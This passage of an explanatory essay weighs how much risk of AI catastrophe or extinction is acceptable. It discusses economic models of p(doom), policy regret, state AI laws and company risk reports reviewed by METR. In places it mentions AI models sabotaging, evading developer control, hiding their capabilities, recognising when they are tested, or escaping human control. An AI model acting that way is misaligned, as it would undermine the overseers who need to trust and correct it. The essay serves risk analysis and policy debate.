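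That assumption sets "relative risk aversion", which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, at 1. If it is 2 instead, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4%.

Jones finds that longer lives could justify a higher risk of extinction from AI than extra wealth could. If people discount the future by 1% a year and AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the discounted length of an average life would rise from 50 years to 67. People who cared only about their own survival would then accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 25%.

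In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask a similar question about an AI takeover. In their model, the economy grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover. With one, it might grow at 30% a year, or everyone might die immediately. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that a planner acting for humanity would accept, at a discount rate of 3%.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk |
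|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The economists prefer 1.5, because most studies of individuals find a value above 1. They conclude that the planner would probably avoid developing such AI unless it was almost completely safe. At 1.5, raising the promised growth rate from 5% to 40% only increases the acceptable risk from 0.11% to 0.30%.

The threshold falls so sharply because the model caps wellbeing once risk aversion is above 1, and its assumptions put people very close to that cap already. The model gives life zero value at a minimum level of consumption, and the published results fit a present-day consumption about 47,000 times that minimum. The 47,000 looks like a figure in dollars, with the minimum set at one dollar a year. With risk aversion at 1.5, people today would then have 99.5% of the greatest possible wellbeing, so AI could add almost nothing. If the minimum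 were instead a hundredth of today's consumption, the same calculation would give a threshold of about 6%.

The planner's risk threshold could be 0.28% or 6%, depending on a technical choice that most readers would not notice. Taken at face value, the XPT medians for superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) are both too high under the first threshold and both acceptable under the second.

The discount rate matters most when extinction comes later. At 3% a year, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because everything after that date has only 0.28% of the total weight. At 1%, the planner would require at least 613 years. The distant future dominates Bostrom's calculation, and discounting prevents that here, but many philosophers think it is wrong to count people for less because they will be born later.

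Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with risk aversion at 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because consumption in this scenario grows eightfold in seven years, so people would reach each level of consumption about seven years later than they otherwise would.

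They add that even someone with LeCun's low estimate should give up at least 10% of consumption each year. This overstates his position because they assume a 1% chance of immediate extinction after a takeover and a similar chance 50 years later, while LeCun's figure of under 0.01% also reflects his view that a takeover is very unlikely. For an immediate risk of 0.01%, the same formula gives about 0.2% of consumption. That would still be over $100 billion a year worldwide, compared with the roughly $50 million they report people spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

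In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones reaches a similar conclusion without counting benefits to future generations. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of America's economic output per head. He also points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to fight Covid, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of the population. The main unknown in his calculation is how much the spending would reduce the risk. If nobody knows how to make AI safer, spending 5% of output on it could be a waste even at a p(doom) of 20%.

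### Policies for a wide range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather avoid such calculations. They want governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on their essay that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

Of the three invented measures, only testing is worth its cost at 0.01%, so it alone meets Narayanan and Kapoor's criterion. But testing removes just a tenth of the risk. One way to compare the measures is by "regret", meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best of the three would have.

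| Measure | Regret if the risk is 0.01% | Regret if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | None | $172 trillion |
| Pause | $4.9 trillion | $41 trillion |
| Ban | $99.7 trillion | None |

A government that wanted to minimize its worst possible regret would choose the pause, even though other measures are better at both ends of the range of probabilities. The choice depends on that range, and a government confident that the risk was below 0.1% would choose testing instead. A government using this rule does not have to settle on a single probability, but it still needs some idea of which probabilities to take seriously.

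Another option is to start with cheap measures and prepare costly ones in case warning signs appear. A government might fund testing now and negotiate the terms of a pause in advance. This works well if the danger grows slowly and shows up in tests. If AI improves very fast, or if models hide what they can do, the warning signs might appear too late.

### Laws that describe the risk in words

The two best-known state AI safety laws in the United States set numerical thresholds for harm but not for its probability. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping to make a biological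 weapon or evading its developer's control.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. Neither state's law gives a percentage above which a risk becomes "material" or "unreasonable".

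Judges sometimes interpret such words with the same arithmetic as economists. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Courts seldom have actual numbers for his formula, and for AI catastrophes they would have only disputed estimates.

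Governments use probabilities for planning. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register puts acute dangers such as pandemics and power cuts into likelihood bands, the lowest of which is under 0.2%. It lists AI among the "chronic" risks, which it doesn't put into bands.

### What companies mean by "low"

AI companies also prefer words to numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. In February 2026 Anthropic described the sabotage risk from its newer model Claude Opus 4.6 in almost the same words. In August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

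A reader can tell that the company became more worried, but not by how much. Its estimate of the risk might have risen from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, or from 0.5% to 3%. The pause in the earlier example would be well worth its cost at 3%, but a waste of money at one in 10,000.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its reasoning as a chain of claims graded by likelihood. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a dangerous flaw that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Of the four lines of evidence supporting this claim, two make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely".

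Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, or odds of 7 to 13. Someone who started at even odds and treated the four as independent would multiply them:

1/4 × 1/4 × 7/13 × 7/13 ≈ 0.018

That is a probability of about 2%, but if all four rely on the same mistaken assumption, they are worth little more than one, and the probability is nearer 20%. When the risk is described in words instead of numbers, it is easy to miss how much it depends on whether the four share a weakness. Anthropic lists one possible shared weakness among the report's limitations. Models may recognise more often than the company believes that they are being tested.

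METR, the independent evaluator, has reviewed several of these assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. The reviewers thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

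This is a judgement of low risk made with low analytic confidence, and quoting the risk level or the confidence level alone would mislead people. Most of the risk may come from the chance that the assessment is wrong. A low rating based on the models' weak capabilities will also go out of date as soon as the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

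METR has been harder on Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research. The company based its February rating of "very low" mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, and METR concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the evidence didn't adequately support the rating. In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had kept its rating at "low" with noticeably less confidence, partly because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

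Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI might try to escape human control. Replacing "low" risk with a percentage would make these claims easier to dispute, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

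It is also unclear what a company would do if its rating rose to "high". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin objected that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, the company considers the risk rating but isn't bound by it.

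### Proposals for a numerical limit

Regulators in some other industries set numerical limits on risk. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system less than once in a billion flight hours. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that a tolerable risk of extinction from AI might be about one in 100 million per year.

Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate what he calls the "Compton constant", the probability that humanity will lose control of a superintelligence. He named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly approved the first nuclear test after learning that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about one in three million. Tegmark's own estimate for AI is over 90%, so he would forbid superintelligence for now, as would Russell.

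A limit like Russell's would force companies to say how much danger they think it is acceptable to impose on everyone else, instead of avoiding the question with words such as "low". The public could debate how much danger is acceptable without knowing anything about neural networks.

The main objection is that nobody could show that a company had met the limit. As with the collider calculations, the chance of a mistake in the company's safety argument could easily add more risk than the limit allows. In practice the rule would work as a ban, and some of its supporters would welcome that.

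A looser limit might be easier to meet, but it would also be easier to manipulate. If regulators allowed any model with an estimated risk under 1%, a company could look for experts who would say 0.9%, and nobody could prove them wrong. Small risks also add up. If each new model carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the industry released 20 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a decade would be about 18%.

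In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a compromise in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set capability thresholds, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Companies would base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. Someone still has to judge how an ability affects that chance, but other experts can examine that judgement before the company releases the model.
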